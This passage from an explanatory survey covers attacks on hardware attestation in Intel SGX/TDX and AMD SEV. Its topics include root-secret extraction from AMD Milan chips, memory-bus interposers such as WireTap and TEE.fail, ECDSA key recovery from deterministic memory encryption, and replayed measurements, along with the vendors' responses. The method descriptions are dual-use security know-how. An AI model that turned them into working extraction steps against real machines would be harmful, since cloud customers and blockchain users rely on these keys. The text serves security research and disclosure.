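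The freeze could not protect seeds already delivered to vulnerable machines. SGX.Fail divides the attack into a preparation phase, in which a node joins and stores the sealed seed, and an exploitation phase, in which the attacker decrypts it. Only the preparation phase had a deadline, so someone who joined in August 2022 without any special skill could keep the sealed file and the unpatched machine and decrypt the seed years later.

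Secret Network and the researchers disagree about how likely this is. Secret Network says it is confident that no data leaked. Fewer than 5% of nodes were vulnerable, and only about 20 vulnerable machines joined after ÆPIC Leak became public, including the researchers' own. The developers linked nearly all the others to known participants. But the researchers point out that an attacker with an ordinary node could have copied the seed to a vulnerable machine without registering that machine on the blockchain. Secret Network considers this theoretically possible but not plausible. Its evidence is registration records, which would not show such a copy, so they make a leak less likely but do not rule it out.

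The developers later replaced the seed. Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation* explains that new data uses the new seed, while data from before the upgrade remains encrypted under the old one. Nodes now hold both. Anyone with the old seed can still read the earlier transactions, and no patch or new key can change that, because copies of the encrypted data are already public. Likewise, TCB recovery can't protect secrets that users have already sent to a compromised enclave, only what they send afterwards.

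For this reason, van Schaik and colleagues advise developers not to protect everything with one master key and to plan for the next recovery. Secret Network responded faster in 2025 to WireTap, a physical attack that Intel considered outside SGX's protection. Secret Network says that before the attack became public, it had stopped accepting new nodes, limited the network to a list of trusted ones and changed the seed again.

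### PowerDVD

CyberLink's PowerDVD software plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on PCs and uses an enclave to protect the keys that decrypt them. Before sending these keys to a PC, CyberLink's server checks an attestation report. Intel's service correctly identified unpatched machines as out of date, but CyberLink accepted them anyway.

Van Schaik's group used Foreshadow to extract the attestation key from a Skylake laptop processor that still lacked the 2018 patch for that attack. They then ran CyberLink's enclave code as an ordinary program and used the key to sign a report describing it as a protected enclave. CyberLink's server accepted the report and sent the disc keys. The researchers used these to play an unmodified disc in VLC, a free video player, on a Linux computer without SGX.

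Retiring the old EPID group had therefore not disabled the stolen key. It had only changed the status that verifiers saw, which CyberLink had chosen to ignore. The choice was understandable. Few PowerDVD customers would update a BIOS to watch a film, and Intel had dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors, which left CyberLink with a shrinking supply of older machines. Refusing the unpatched ones would have turned away paying customers whose machines were mostly not being used for an attack.

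The researchers recommended that CyberLink give different keys to small groups of users, so that a pirated film would reveal which group's key had leaked. CyberLink could then revoke that key for future discs. It would still accept insecure machines, but one leaked key would do less damage.

### Intel's current rules

Intel has since made the second step easier and given verifiers more control over the fourth. Under DCAP, an operating system can now install some microcode updates and raise the version number without a BIOS update. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* shows which fixes qualify. For SGX, the operator must shut down every enclave first. The latest recovery listed there, number 21, covers flaws in the TDX module, which some cloud operators can replace without restarting the machine. Other recent flaws still require a new BIOS.

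Intel now publishes its list of patch levels in two versions. The "early" version takes effect at about the time a flaw becomes public, and the "standard" version follows 12 months later. These are the dates for the three most recent recoveries on Intel's page:

| Recovery | "Early" list | "Standard" list |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

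A strict verifier is better off than in 2022, because it can reject unpatched machines as soon as Intel publishes the early list. A verifier that keeps the default setting is worse off, because it will not require the TDX fixes of February 2026 until February 2027, a longer wait than the 210 days Intel first planned for ÆPIC Leak. Scott_R_Intel confirms that the default is "standard" in an announcement on Intel's forum, *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*.

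The delay used to be much shorter. Intel's older guidance describes how a data centre could give itself a grace period by downloading the old list the day before the new one appeared, then patching its machines before fetching the new one. In *Act now*, written for the security company Fortanix, Beekman (2025) reports that valid lists were once at most six weeks apart. The gap grew to six months with the March 2024 recovery and to twelve months with the November 2024 recovery.

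Beekman also described how a cloud company could abuse the gap. A verifier may get its copy of the list from the company whose machines it is checking. That company could put off patching for a year and supply the older list, and the verifier could not tell from the signature alone, because Intel signs both lists. Fortanix, which sells attestation software, reported this to Intel in September 2024. In April 2025, Intel began publishing signed numbers that show which recovery each list belongs to. These protect a verifier only if it checks the number and sets a minimum.

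Intel defends grace periods by arguing that an immediate change of status could deny service to a large share of a company's users. Its own verification service, Trust Authority, applies each new list at once, but Intel still advises customers that they may need to accept out-of-date machines, within defined limits, to keep their businesses running. Mistakes in the list can also shut out properly patched machines. Scott_R_Intel acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that the early list for recovery 19 required a BIOS update in May 2025 where a simpler one should have been enough.

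Recovery also depends on Intel continuing to support the chip. When general updates end, Intel may offer more for a fee. After all support ends, Intel stops assessing the chip for flaws, and from the next recovery onwards the chip can't get a positive attestation result under the newest list.

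## What if the secret beneath the attestation keys is extracted?

TCB recovery works only while the root secret, from which a chip derives its other keys, stays secret. Anyone who extracts it can compute the chip's attestation key for every patch level, including those the vendor has not released yet. New firmware cannot help, because the root secret never changes. Researchers extracted such secrets from AMD server processors in 2021, using about $42 of equipment, and again in 2026, using only software. One researcher has extracted Intel's equivalent, but only in encrypted form.

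### AMD's first attestation keys

SEV, AMD's first technology for confidential virtual machines, gave each processor a Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), which authenticated the other keys used in attestation. Firmware updates did not change the CEK. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) used flaws in the Secure Processor's firmware to extract CEKs from the EPYC Naples series, the first processors with SEV. They proved this without publishing the keys by using them to sign the title of their paper, *Insecure Until Proven Updated*.

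AMD had already fixed these flaws, but a Naples chip would load any firmware version that AMD had signed. A cloud company could reinstall an old version, extract the key and claim to be running the new one. An attacker could also use a CEK from any Naples processor, not just the customer's, to pose as a legitimate destination when a virtual machine moved between computers, and so receive the contents of its memory. Buhren and colleagues concluded that no software update could fix this, and proposed a new design that would let AMD restore trust after a key leaked.

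### How the versioned key works

AMD adopted a similar idea in SEV-SNP, which arrived with the third generation of EPYC processors, called Milan. The attestation key became the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which depends on the firmware's version number. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out the method by reverse engineering. It is a hash chain of the kind that TCB recovery needs. Let $s_{255}$ be the root secret, $H$ the hash function SHA-384, and $v$ a version number from 0 to 255. The seed for version $v$ is

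$$s_v = H^{\,255-v}(s_{255})$$

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies $H$. For version 12 the chip hashes the root secret 243 times, and for version 10 it does so 245 times. It follows that

$$s_{10} = H(H(s_{12})).$$

Version 12 can therefore compute version 10's seed with two more hashes, but version 10 cannot compute version 12's.

The BootROM is the first code that the Secure Processor runs, and AMD builds it permanently into the chip. It reads the root secret from fuses, tiny components that each store one bit. It hashes the secret as many times as the version number requires and passes only the results to the next program, the bootloader. It then blocks all reading of the secret fuses until the machine loses power. AMD signs the part of the firmware file that contains the version number, so an attacker cannot simply relabel old firmware as new.

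Because each updatable component has its own version number, the chip joins several such chains. After the first number, it puts eight zero bytes in front of the result and hashes it again. The chain for the next component, with version number $w$, starts from there:

$$t_{255} = H(0^8 \,\|\, s_v), \qquad t_w = H^{\,255-w}(t_{255}).$$

Without the zeros, the key would depend only on the sum of the version numbers, so an old bootloader with new microcode could have the same key as a new bootloader with old microcode. The chip turns the last value in the sequence into a signing key, and AMD issues a certificate for that chip and that exact combination of versions.

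AMD let newer firmware compute older keys so that an operator can report a lower version than the one installed when other software needs it. As a result, a flawed old bootloader can compute valid keys for the highest possible version of everything that loads after it. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues do not count this as a vulnerability, because the bootloader's own low version number still appears in the report, but it means a verifier must set a minimum version for every component.

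An attacker who steals only $s_{10}$ cannot satisfy a verifier that requires version 12, but one who obtains $s_{255}$ can hash it 243 times and sign as version 12, or 235 times and sign as version 20 before AMD has written that version. Version 255 requires no hashing, so its seed is the root secret. Anyone who can make a chip accept their own firmware, labelled as version 255, therefore receives the root secret from the BootROM.

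### Extraction by voltage glitching

Buhren, Jacob and colleagues extracted this secret from AMD's EPYC processors in 2021. The BootROM checks a public key before using it to verify the firmware, and the researchers briefly lowered the processor's supply voltage during that check. A sudden drop can make a processor skip or corrupt an instruction, so the BootROM occasionally accepted the researchers' key in place of AMD's. Fewer than two attempts in a thousand succeeded even after tuning, but a $30 microcontroller restarted the machine and tried again automatically. On average, success took 13.5 minutes on the first generation of EPYC and 46.5 minutes on the third.

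The attack worked on all three AMD processor generations that supported SEV at the time. It extracted the unversioned CEK on each and, on the Milan processor, the VCEKs for every possible combination of versions. Three members of the team later took part in a similar attack on AMD's firmware TPM. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

SEV-SNP relies on whoever houses the machine to prevent physical attacks, but this doesn't stop an attacker from buying a processor, extracting its secret at home and signing reports about virtual machines running anywhere. A verifier that accepts any genuine AMD chip has no defence, whereas one that accepts only a particular data centre's known chips would at least detect an unfamiliar identifier.

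### Extraction from Milan by software alone

Shen and Qin (2026) removed the need for physical access in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. Their first attack, MilanLaunchy, let them run their own code on Milan's Secure Processor. They then used it in a second attack, BadFuse, to recover the root secret.

MilanLaunchy exploits a mistake in how Milan handled encrypted firmware. AMD's signature covered the encrypted file rather than the program inside it, and did not cover the decryption key. A separate check protected that key, but the check relied on a secret that is the same in every Milan processor. Anyone who extracts this secret from one chip can substitute a different decryption key on all of them. A wrong key turns the firmware into gibberish, but an attacker can search for a few minutes and find one that turns the first instruction into a jump. The jump leads to the attacker's own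 code, which the BootROM has copied into memory, rejected and failed to erase.

AMD had disclosed the decryption flaw in 2021, with few details, and in response had stopped using encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. Milan processors will still load the old firmware, because the BootROM accepts old versions and nobody can change it. But until BadFuse, an attacker who took over the old firmware obtained only the seed for the lowest version, and the hash chain prevented them from deriving the seeds for higher versions.

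BadFuse exploits the fuses. The BootROM blocks the bootloader from reading the root secret, but Shen and Qin found that nothing stopped the bootloader from writing to the same fuses. They describe two ways to use this:

1. Milan has an undocumented feature that lets a set of fuses hold the hash of a replacement public key. If they do, the BootROM trusts that key instead of AMD's. The attacker writes in a key of their own, signs firmware labelled as version 255 and receives the root secret, as in the glitching attack.
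2. A fuse that stores 0 can change to 1 but never back. The attacker sets one bit of the root secret to 1, restarts the machine and checks whether its attestation key has changed. If it has, the bit was 0, and if not, it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the whole secret.

AMD had designed error correction and a checksum for these fuses, which would have detected so many altered bits, but had left both switched off. The second method destroys the chip's copy of the secret by setting every bit to 1. The attacker can still compute the original keys on any computer, and AMD's certificates for those keys remain valid unless AMD revokes them.

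Either method allowed the researchers to forge valid reports for any firmware version, including unreleased ones. They used an EPYC 7413 processor and replaced its firmware through the server's remote-management controller. An attacker needs control of the host, the ability to change its firmware and permission to restart it. A cloud company has all of these, and is the adversary that SEV-SNP is meant to withstand. Instead of using the VCEK, some cloud companies sign reports with a key that AMD issues to them, but this is no safer, because the VCEK protects that key's delivery to the chip.

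### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD first set publication for 24 February, then asked for a delay until 12 May because the flaw also affected some Threadripper PRO workstation processors. The researchers reported BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because BadFuse depended on MilanLaunchy, which exploited a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

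AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (12 May 2026) describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on newer firmware. This is true, but the cloud company decides which firmware a machine runs. After the 2021 fix, customers relied on the version number in the attestation report to detect old firmware, and BadFuse makes that number forgeable. AMD is also right that BadFuse requires an earlier attack, but on Milan that attack is permanently available. For Threadripper PRO, AMD recommends preventing unauthorised changes to the memory chip that holds the firmware. This can protect a machine's owner from outsiders, but it does not help a cloud customer who needs protection from the owner.

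### Which later chips are affected

Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. Its successors, Genoa and Turin, also check a signed hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. The researchers report no test of the fuses on Genoa and Turin, so it is unknown whether they have write protection. An attacker would first need another way to run code on the Secure Processor in these chips.

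AMD has since disclosed possible ways to do so. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a bulletin from August, describes an attack that Shen reported separately. The attack needs physical access and affects Milan, Genoa and Turin. AMD had released fixes for the main server models in November and December 2025. The bulletin does not report that anyone extracted a root secret this way. In a bulletin from May, AMD (2026) describes a missing lock on some registers in EPYC processors. This flaw could let a local administrator access the chip's internal management network and possibly run code on the Secure Processor. On Milan, the Secure Processor reaches the fuses through that network.

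| Processors | What researchers have extracted |
|---|---|
| Naples (first generation) | CEK, through firmware flaws (2019) and voltage glitching (2021) |
| Rome (second) | CEK, through voltage glitching (2021) |
| Milan (third) | CEK and the root secret of the VCEKs, through voltage glitching (2021); the root secret again, through software alone (2026) |
| Genoa and Turin (fourth and fifth) | No root secret in the work described here |

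### Ermolov and Intel's fuse keys

Intel processors with SGX also hold two root secrets in fuses, which attacks such as Foreshadow cannot reach. Attestation depends on the root provisioning key, and encrypted storage on the root sealing key. On 26 August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the Russian security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted both.

He had done so on a low-cost Celeron processor from the discontinued Gemini Lake family. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel replied that he had needed physical access and had used flaws that had had patches since 2017. Mithril Security traces the leak to microcode that failed to erase the two values properly.

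More importantly, both values were still encrypted. The key that encrypts them, called the global wrapping key, is part of the processor's circuitry. Ermolov did not have it, so he could not forge a report. Mithril Security reports that Ermolov agreed with Intel on this, though Mithril had built a product on SGX and so had a reason to reassure customers. Intel does not officially document the wrapping key, so outsiders know about it mainly from researchers who studied Intel's patents.

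The extraction still removed one of two layers of protection. Each chip has its own fuse keys, but all chips made from the same mask, the template that prints the circuit onto silicon, share a wrapping key. Anyone who extracted it from one chip could decrypt fuse keys copied from any of the others. Mithril Security expects reading the wrapping key from the circuitry to be far harder than reading fuses, and considers a software flaw the more realistic danger. MilanLaunchy shows the risk of shared secrets, since it also depended on one common to every Milan processor. Patches can prevent further copying of Intel's fuse keys, but any existing copy will match its chip for as long as the chip lasts.

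### What a vendor can and cannot patch

A vendor can replace anything that a chip loads from outside when it starts, but nothing that the factory built into the silicon.

| Part of the chip | Can the vendor change it after sale? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and microcode | Yes, though some chips still load old versions | Naples firmware leaked the CEK |
| BootROM | No | Milan's BootROM runs altered firmware |
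| Write protection for fuses | Only if the circuit exists and is switched off | Milan's bootloader can write to secret fuses |
| Root secret in fuses | No; further writing can only destroy it | Researchers extracted Milan's |
| Keys built into the circuitry | No | No known extraction of Intel's wrapping key |

A vendor can sometimes work around a flaw in a part that can't be changed. AMD's processors load microcode updates using code in read-only memory, and AMD disclosed that this code checked signatures improperly, which let a local administrator load malicious microcode. According to Shen and Qin, AMD addressed this with updates that carry higher version numbers, which a verifier can require. But a verifier can't trust a version number if the root secret beneath it has been extracted. If AMD wrote Milan firmware that blocks writing to the fuses, an attacker with that secret could load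 an older version and forge the number.

For new chips, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues proposed deriving the key from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number, so that an attacker's firmware would produce a key that matched no certificate. But every update, even one unrelated to security, would then change the key, and newer firmware could no longer produce older keys. The design should stop the glitching attack and the first BadFuse method, but not the second, which recovers the root secret one bit at a time. Against the second method, Shen and Qin recommend write protection or switching on the unused error checks.

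For Milan chips already in use, AMD can revoke the certificates of any chip whose secret it knows has leaked. To protect against undiscovered leaks, a verifier can reject the whole Milan generation. This is technically easy because AMD uses a different root key for each generation, but it also excludes every uncompromised Milan machine.

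## How are attestation keys read from the memory bus?

An attacker with physical access to a server can read its attestation keys from the memory bus, the wires that connect the processor to its memory modules. The attacker fits a small circuit board called an interposer between a module and its slot and records the traffic. Processors with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP encrypt protected data on the bus. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that obtain keys from the encrypted traffic without breaking the cipher.

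### Deterministic encryption

A server processor encrypts protected data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. Intel and AMD both use the AES cipher on blocks of 16 bytes. The ciphertext $C$ depends on the data $P$, a secret key $K$ and the block's address $a$:

$$C = E_K(P, a)$$

Asad and colleagues explain that the formula includes the address so that an encrypted block decrypts to nonsense if an attacker copies it to another place in memory. But nothing in the formula changes with time, and the key stays the same while the machine runs. The encryption is therefore deterministic, meaning that if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the bus both times.

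Suppose that a program collects votes and writes each one to the same address, as 1 for yes and 0 for no. An observer on the memory bus casts the first vote, a yes, and then watches four more arrive. Each ciphertext is really 16 bytes long, but two characters are enough to show the idea:

| Vote | Ciphertext on the bus | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the observer's own) | A7 | A7 means yes |
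| 2 | 3C | No |
| 3 | A7 | Yes |
| 4 | A7 | Yes |
| 5 | 3C | No |

The observer still doesn't know the encryption key but has a dictionary with two entries, which is enough for this program. Intel (2026) calls its own memory encryption a codebook for this reason, and notes that an attacker can build four separate dictionaries for each 64-byte line of memory. A longer encryption key would not prevent this, because the attacker never tries to guess the key.

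The method works only on data with few possible values. A block that holds a random 128-bit key could have any of $2^{128}$ values, and an observer who sees its ciphertext once has nothing to compare it with. Attackers therefore watch the calculations that use a key.

### From ciphertexts to a signing key

Constant-time code hides a secret from anyone watching its branches and memory addresses, but the values it writes can still depend on the secret. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a common pattern in which a program goes through a secret bit by bit and writes to the same location each time. If the bit is 1, the program writes a new value, and if it is 0, it rewrites the old one. The timing and addresses are identical, but the ciphertext changes only when the bit is 1.

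The assessment considered whether software alone could make this comparison in TDX by using the feature that moves a running virtual machine to another computer. An attacker would have to export a page of memory $2^{64}$ times before the encryption repeated, which would take more than 500 years at a billion exports a second. Hypervisors on AMD processors could once read a virtual machine's ciphertext directly, and researchers used this to infer its data. AMD responded with ciphertext hiding, which prevents anyone but the owner from reading the ciphertext through the memory controller. Intel's chips return a fixed pattern in place of the ciphertext. Neither measure affects an interposer, which reads the ciphertext from the wires.

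Intel's current attestation keys use a signature scheme called ECDSA. For each signature, the signer picks a fresh secret number $k$, derives a public number $r$ from it and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n$$

where $d$ is the private key, $h$ is a hash of the message and $n$ is a public constant. The signature consists of $r$ and $s$, so anyone who holds a signed report knows everything here except $k$ and $d$. Anyone who also learns $k$ can work out the private key:

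$$d = r^{-1}(s k - h) \bmod n.$$

With an interposer, an attacker can recover the whole random number from one signature. CacheQuote needed thousands of signatures because each one revealed at most a few bits of it.

The leak comes from the calculation of $r$, in which the signer multiplies a fixed point on a curve by $k$. To save time, the program first prepares a table of small multiples of the point, then uses a few bits of $k$ at a time to pick entries from it. With four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit $k$ takes 64 picks. Constant-time code can hide which entry it picks by reading all 16, but it must then write the chosen one to memory. An observer who knows how each of the 16 entries looks when encrypted at that address can identify the chosen one and so learn four bits of $k$. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering an Intel attestation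 key this way from a single signing operation.

### Why SGX on personal computers resisted

Intel first released SGX on processors for personal computers, with stronger memory protection. According to Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, the design treated only the inside of the processor package as secure and assumed that attackers could read and alter the memory outside it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes its resistance to an encryption input that varied on every write. If $n$ stands for that input,

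$$C = E_K(P, a, n)$$

and all five votes in the example would produce different ciphertexts.

The processor also checked that data read from memory was what it had last written there, so an attacker couldn't put back an old copy (a guarantee called freshness). This check needed a counter for every block, but the chip had no room for them all. The processor kept most of them in ordinary memory, protected by a tree of further counters, and held only the top of the tree on the chip.

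Gueron acknowledged that the engine did not hide when a program wrote to memory or to which address. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues exploited this in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* by recording the addresses, which travel unencrypted. Their attack revealed only which parts of memory a program used, so constant-time code was still a defence against it. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for this kind of recording equipment.

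Intel abandoned the tree when it brought SGX to large servers. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) give the reasons in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in March 2021. Customers had started to put whole applications into enclaves, which needed far more protected memory. Each added level let the tree cover eight times as much memory, but the processor had to fetch more of the tree from memory, and the tree itself took up space. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) gives a limit of 128 MB for SGX on personal computers and 512 GB on servers. The server limit is 4,096 times as large, so a tree covering it would have needed four more levels.

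| | SGX on personal computers | SGX on servers |
|---|---|---|
| Protected memory | 128 to 512 MB, depending on the source | 512 GB to 1 TB |
| The same data written twice to one address | Different ciphertexts | The same ciphertext |
| Physical tampering with memory | The processor detects it | No protection |
| An old copy physically put back | The processor detects it | No protection |

Johnson and colleagues still listed confidentiality against hardware attacks as a feature of server SGX, but said it held only if the attacker saw the ciphertext once, and not while the system was changing the data. This covers a thief who removes memory modules from a server, but not someone who watches the bus while the server runs. Intel published this limitation more than four years before the WireTap attack used it.

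### WireTap

WireTap worked on servers with DDR4 memory and third-generation Xeon processors. The researchers built the interposer and its recording equipment from second-hand electronics for under $1,000. They slowed the memory traffic enough to record it, and flushed the processor's caches so the enclave's data had to travel over the bus. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that they extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes. The key came from Intel's quoting enclave, on a machine that Intel's attestation system rated fully trusted.

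The researchers used forged reports against blockchain networks that rely on SGX. On Phala and Secret Network, they obtained keys that decrypt private contract data across each network. On Crust, which pays its members to store files, they showed that a member could fake proof of storage.

WireTap only passively records traffic on the memory bus. Battering RAM, which another group published at about the same time, uses a cheaper interposer to redirect memory accesses and doesn't need to extract a key.

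### TEE.fail

Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to record. The TEE.fail team recorded it using tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated logic analysers (instruments that record electrical signals), again for less than $1,000. They tested fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as susceptible to the attack.

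The attacker must also control the operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX or TDX, which gives 16 channels of DDR5 traffic, and the researchers could record only one. They changed the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel, then paused the enclave at chosen moments so they could match its operations to their recordings. Someone who owns the server already has physical access and control of the operating system. An intruder in another company's data centre would need to gain both, but wouldn't need to stay long and could remove the interposer after extracting the key. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, describes an attack that takes three minutes and a version of the equipment that fits in a 17-inch briefcase.

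On AMD's Zen 5, the team extracted an ECDSA signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. The extraction worked even though the library's code was constant-time and the processor supported ciphertext hiding. The key belonged to software in the virtual machine and was not AMD's attestation key, which the Secure Processor holds. The attack can still undermine attestation, because an operator who reads the keys to the customer's encrypted channel from the bus can impersonate the machine that a genuine report describes.

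### One key beneath SGX and TDX

WireTap targeted the attestation key. TEE.fail targeted the key one step above it in Intel's certificate chain, the provisioning certification key (PCK), which certifies attestation keys. TDX relies on SGX enclaves to sign its reports, so every DCAP report depends on a PCK, whether it describes an SGX enclave or a TDX virtual machine.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK from a machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning it had every patch Intel required. They then generated their own attestation keys and certified them with the PCK. A verifier cannot tell that these keys never belonged to an Intel quoting enclave, because the PCK's signature is the evidence that they did. The team could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, including one with a non-Intel processor. TDX encrypts each virtual machine with a separate key, but this gave no protection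 because the attack did not involve a virtual machine.

The usual recovery process fails here. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine. Intel could still issue new PCKs to every machine, but an attacker who kept the server and the interposer could install the update and extract the new key too. Intel can therefore only revoke the individual keys it knows have leaked.

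### The deployments tested

The researchers tested their stolen keys on copies of real services to avoid endangering users. One of these services, BuilderNet, uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator with a forged attestation report could join BuilderNet, read confidential transactions before they took effect and profit by trading ahead of them, and the other participants could not detect it. The researchers also broke the guarantees of dstack, Phala's toolkit for running applications in TDX, including those that use Nvidia's protected graphics processors.

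To attack the Secret Network, the researchers used the interposer on the network's own enclave. They extracted a private key from it and used that key to obtain the master key that protects every contract. They did not forge a report, so better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not have been enough to stop the attack.

### What software can do on existing servers

A program can protect its own data by ensuring that no block repeats. The researchers suggest storing a 64-bit counter, with a random starting value, beside every 64 bits of data, which doubles the memory the data takes up. Intel recommends something similar but warns that randomness added once only makes the dictionary larger, so the added value has to change on every write.

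WireTap also proposes encrypting the signature inside the attestation report. Without $r$ and $s$, an attacker who learns $k$ can't solve for the private key. EPID encrypted signatures for the attestation provider, but DCAP lets anyone act as a verifier, including the attacker, so the signature would again need a recipient that everyone trusted.

Some Intel chips can also store a short authentication code with each line of memory, but according to Intel's comparison, this mode provides only partial confidentiality against physical attacks and no protection against replay. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the cost of owning a server, and that the company was still looking for a better balance.

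### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD say these attacks fall outside their threat models, which define the attackers their products are designed to resist. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Intel declined to give WireTap an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and advised customers to keep servers in secure premises. AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

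Both companies held this position before the attacks. Intel set it out in its 2021 paper, and AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020) excluded integrity attacks on the memory bus of a running machine, which it described as "very complex" and resource-intensive. That reasoning is hard to maintain now that the equipment costs less than $1,000. The exclusion is also less clear than AMD suggests. Its reply to TEE.fail cites a table in the white paper that lists two kinds of physical attack, analysing memory offline and corrupting it while the machine runs. TEE.fail only reads memory while the machine runs, so it fits neither category. AMD had also promised the opposite in an earlier presentation, which lists probing the physical memory interface among the attacks that the company's encryption defends against (AMD, 2016).

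The researchers reply that customers buy these products for protection from whoever runs the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to address. Chuang and colleagues argue more narrowly that server TEEs depend on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. They point especially to blockchain networks that accept any computer with a valid report, wherever it is.

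The vendors' own descriptions support the researchers. Johnson and colleagues wrote of cloud companies that wanted to tell customers their data would stay private without their having to trust the company, even if it deliberately tried to disclose the data. In *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides, Singh recommends the technology wherever "the hosting environment cannot be trusted", but says it protects against only "offline" physical attacks. Goodin found confusing or false assurances from more than a dozen organisations. Nvidia, for example, had claimed protection against anyone with physical access to the servers.

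The products remain useful against other attackers. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, argued that their main benefits are protection from malicious code on the same machine and evidence of what is running, and that full physical protection would need tamper-resistant hardware. A confidential virtual machine can still protect a customer if a criminal steals an administrator's password or finds a bug in the hypervisor. *TEE Anchor* notes that someone has to install an interposer on the machine, which is difficult in a well-guarded data centre. However, guards who work for the cloud company do not protect customers from it.

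Intel's advice to use secure premises is hard to follow, because an attestation report does not show who runs the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) raised this objection four months before WireTap and called for threat models to include physical access. Daniel Genkin, who worked on both attacks, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". A customer who chooses a well-guarded cloud may still be exposed, because an attacker can sign a report with a key extracted elsewhere, and the customer's verifier will accept it unless it also checks which processor the report came from.

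## Can attestation be defeated without stealing a key?

An attacker can deceive a verifier even if every attestation key stays secret. They can change a machine's measurement before the chip signs it, break into a machine after it has produced a true report, or pass off a genuine report about a different machine as a report about this one. In each case the signature comes from a key that Intel or AMD certified, so there is no leaked key to revoke.

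### Why an old copy of memory is dangerous

A processor measures a confidential virtual machine at launch and keeps the measurement in main memory, but signs a report only when the machine requests one. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) explain in *FABRICKED* that AMD's Secure Processor stores the measurement in a 4-kilobyte page, along with a flag that controls whether the host may debug the machine, that is, read and change its memory. When the machine requests a report, the Secure Processor takes the measurement from that page. Anyone who can change the page can therefore choose the measurement that a genuine key signs.

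The Secure Processor encrypts the page, so an attacker cannot simply write a new hash into it. However, they can copy the encrypted data and put it back later. Suppose the approved software runs first and has measurement $M_1$. The page at address $a$ then contains

$$C_1 = E_K(M_1, a).$$

The attacker copies $C_1$, the ciphertext of the approved software's measurement $M_1$, then shuts the machine down and launches an altered one, whose measurement $M_2$ goes to the same address. The attacker then replaces the new ciphertext with $C_1$. Because the key $K$ stays the same until the server restarts, the chip decrypts $C_1$ to $M_1$ and signs a report for the approved software.

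Freshness would prevent this, because the chip could detect that $C_1$ was not the latest data written to that address. SGX on personal computers had this guarantee, but server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP do not. They rely on preventing software from writing to protected memory. In SEV-SNP, the Reverse Map Table records each page's owner and permissions, and the hardware checks the table on each access. Schlüter and colleagues note that nothing else stops the hypervisor from overwriting the page that holds the measurement.

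### BadRAM and Battering RAM

The Reverse Map Table protects addresses, so it fails if an unprotected second address, called an alias, leads to the same memory cells.

BadRAM (2024) made a memory module report more memory than it has when the computer starts, which created aliases, extra addresses that lead to cells that already have an address. Wilke, whose doctoral thesis covers this kind of attack, says it takes only brief physical access to the modules. On SEV-SNP, according to Kowatek's *AMD's trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack*, an attacker can save the hash of an approved virtual machine, start another with a backdoor and replace its hash with the saved one.

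Firmware updates made computers check for aliases at start-up, but Battering RAM (2025) avoided the checks by creating its aliases afterwards. It used an interposer, built for under $50, that changes the address signals while the server is running (Keysight, 2025). The interposer let the researchers falsify attestation on SEV-SNP and read and write SGX enclave memory in plaintext. KU Leuven (2025), where some of the researchers are based, warned that data-centre maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

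Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks were outside their threat models, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* rules out any mitigation for aliasing by an attacker with physical access to the motherboard. However, Battering RAM worked only on DDR4 memory, and DDR5's redesigned commands made the attack impractical.

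### DDRop

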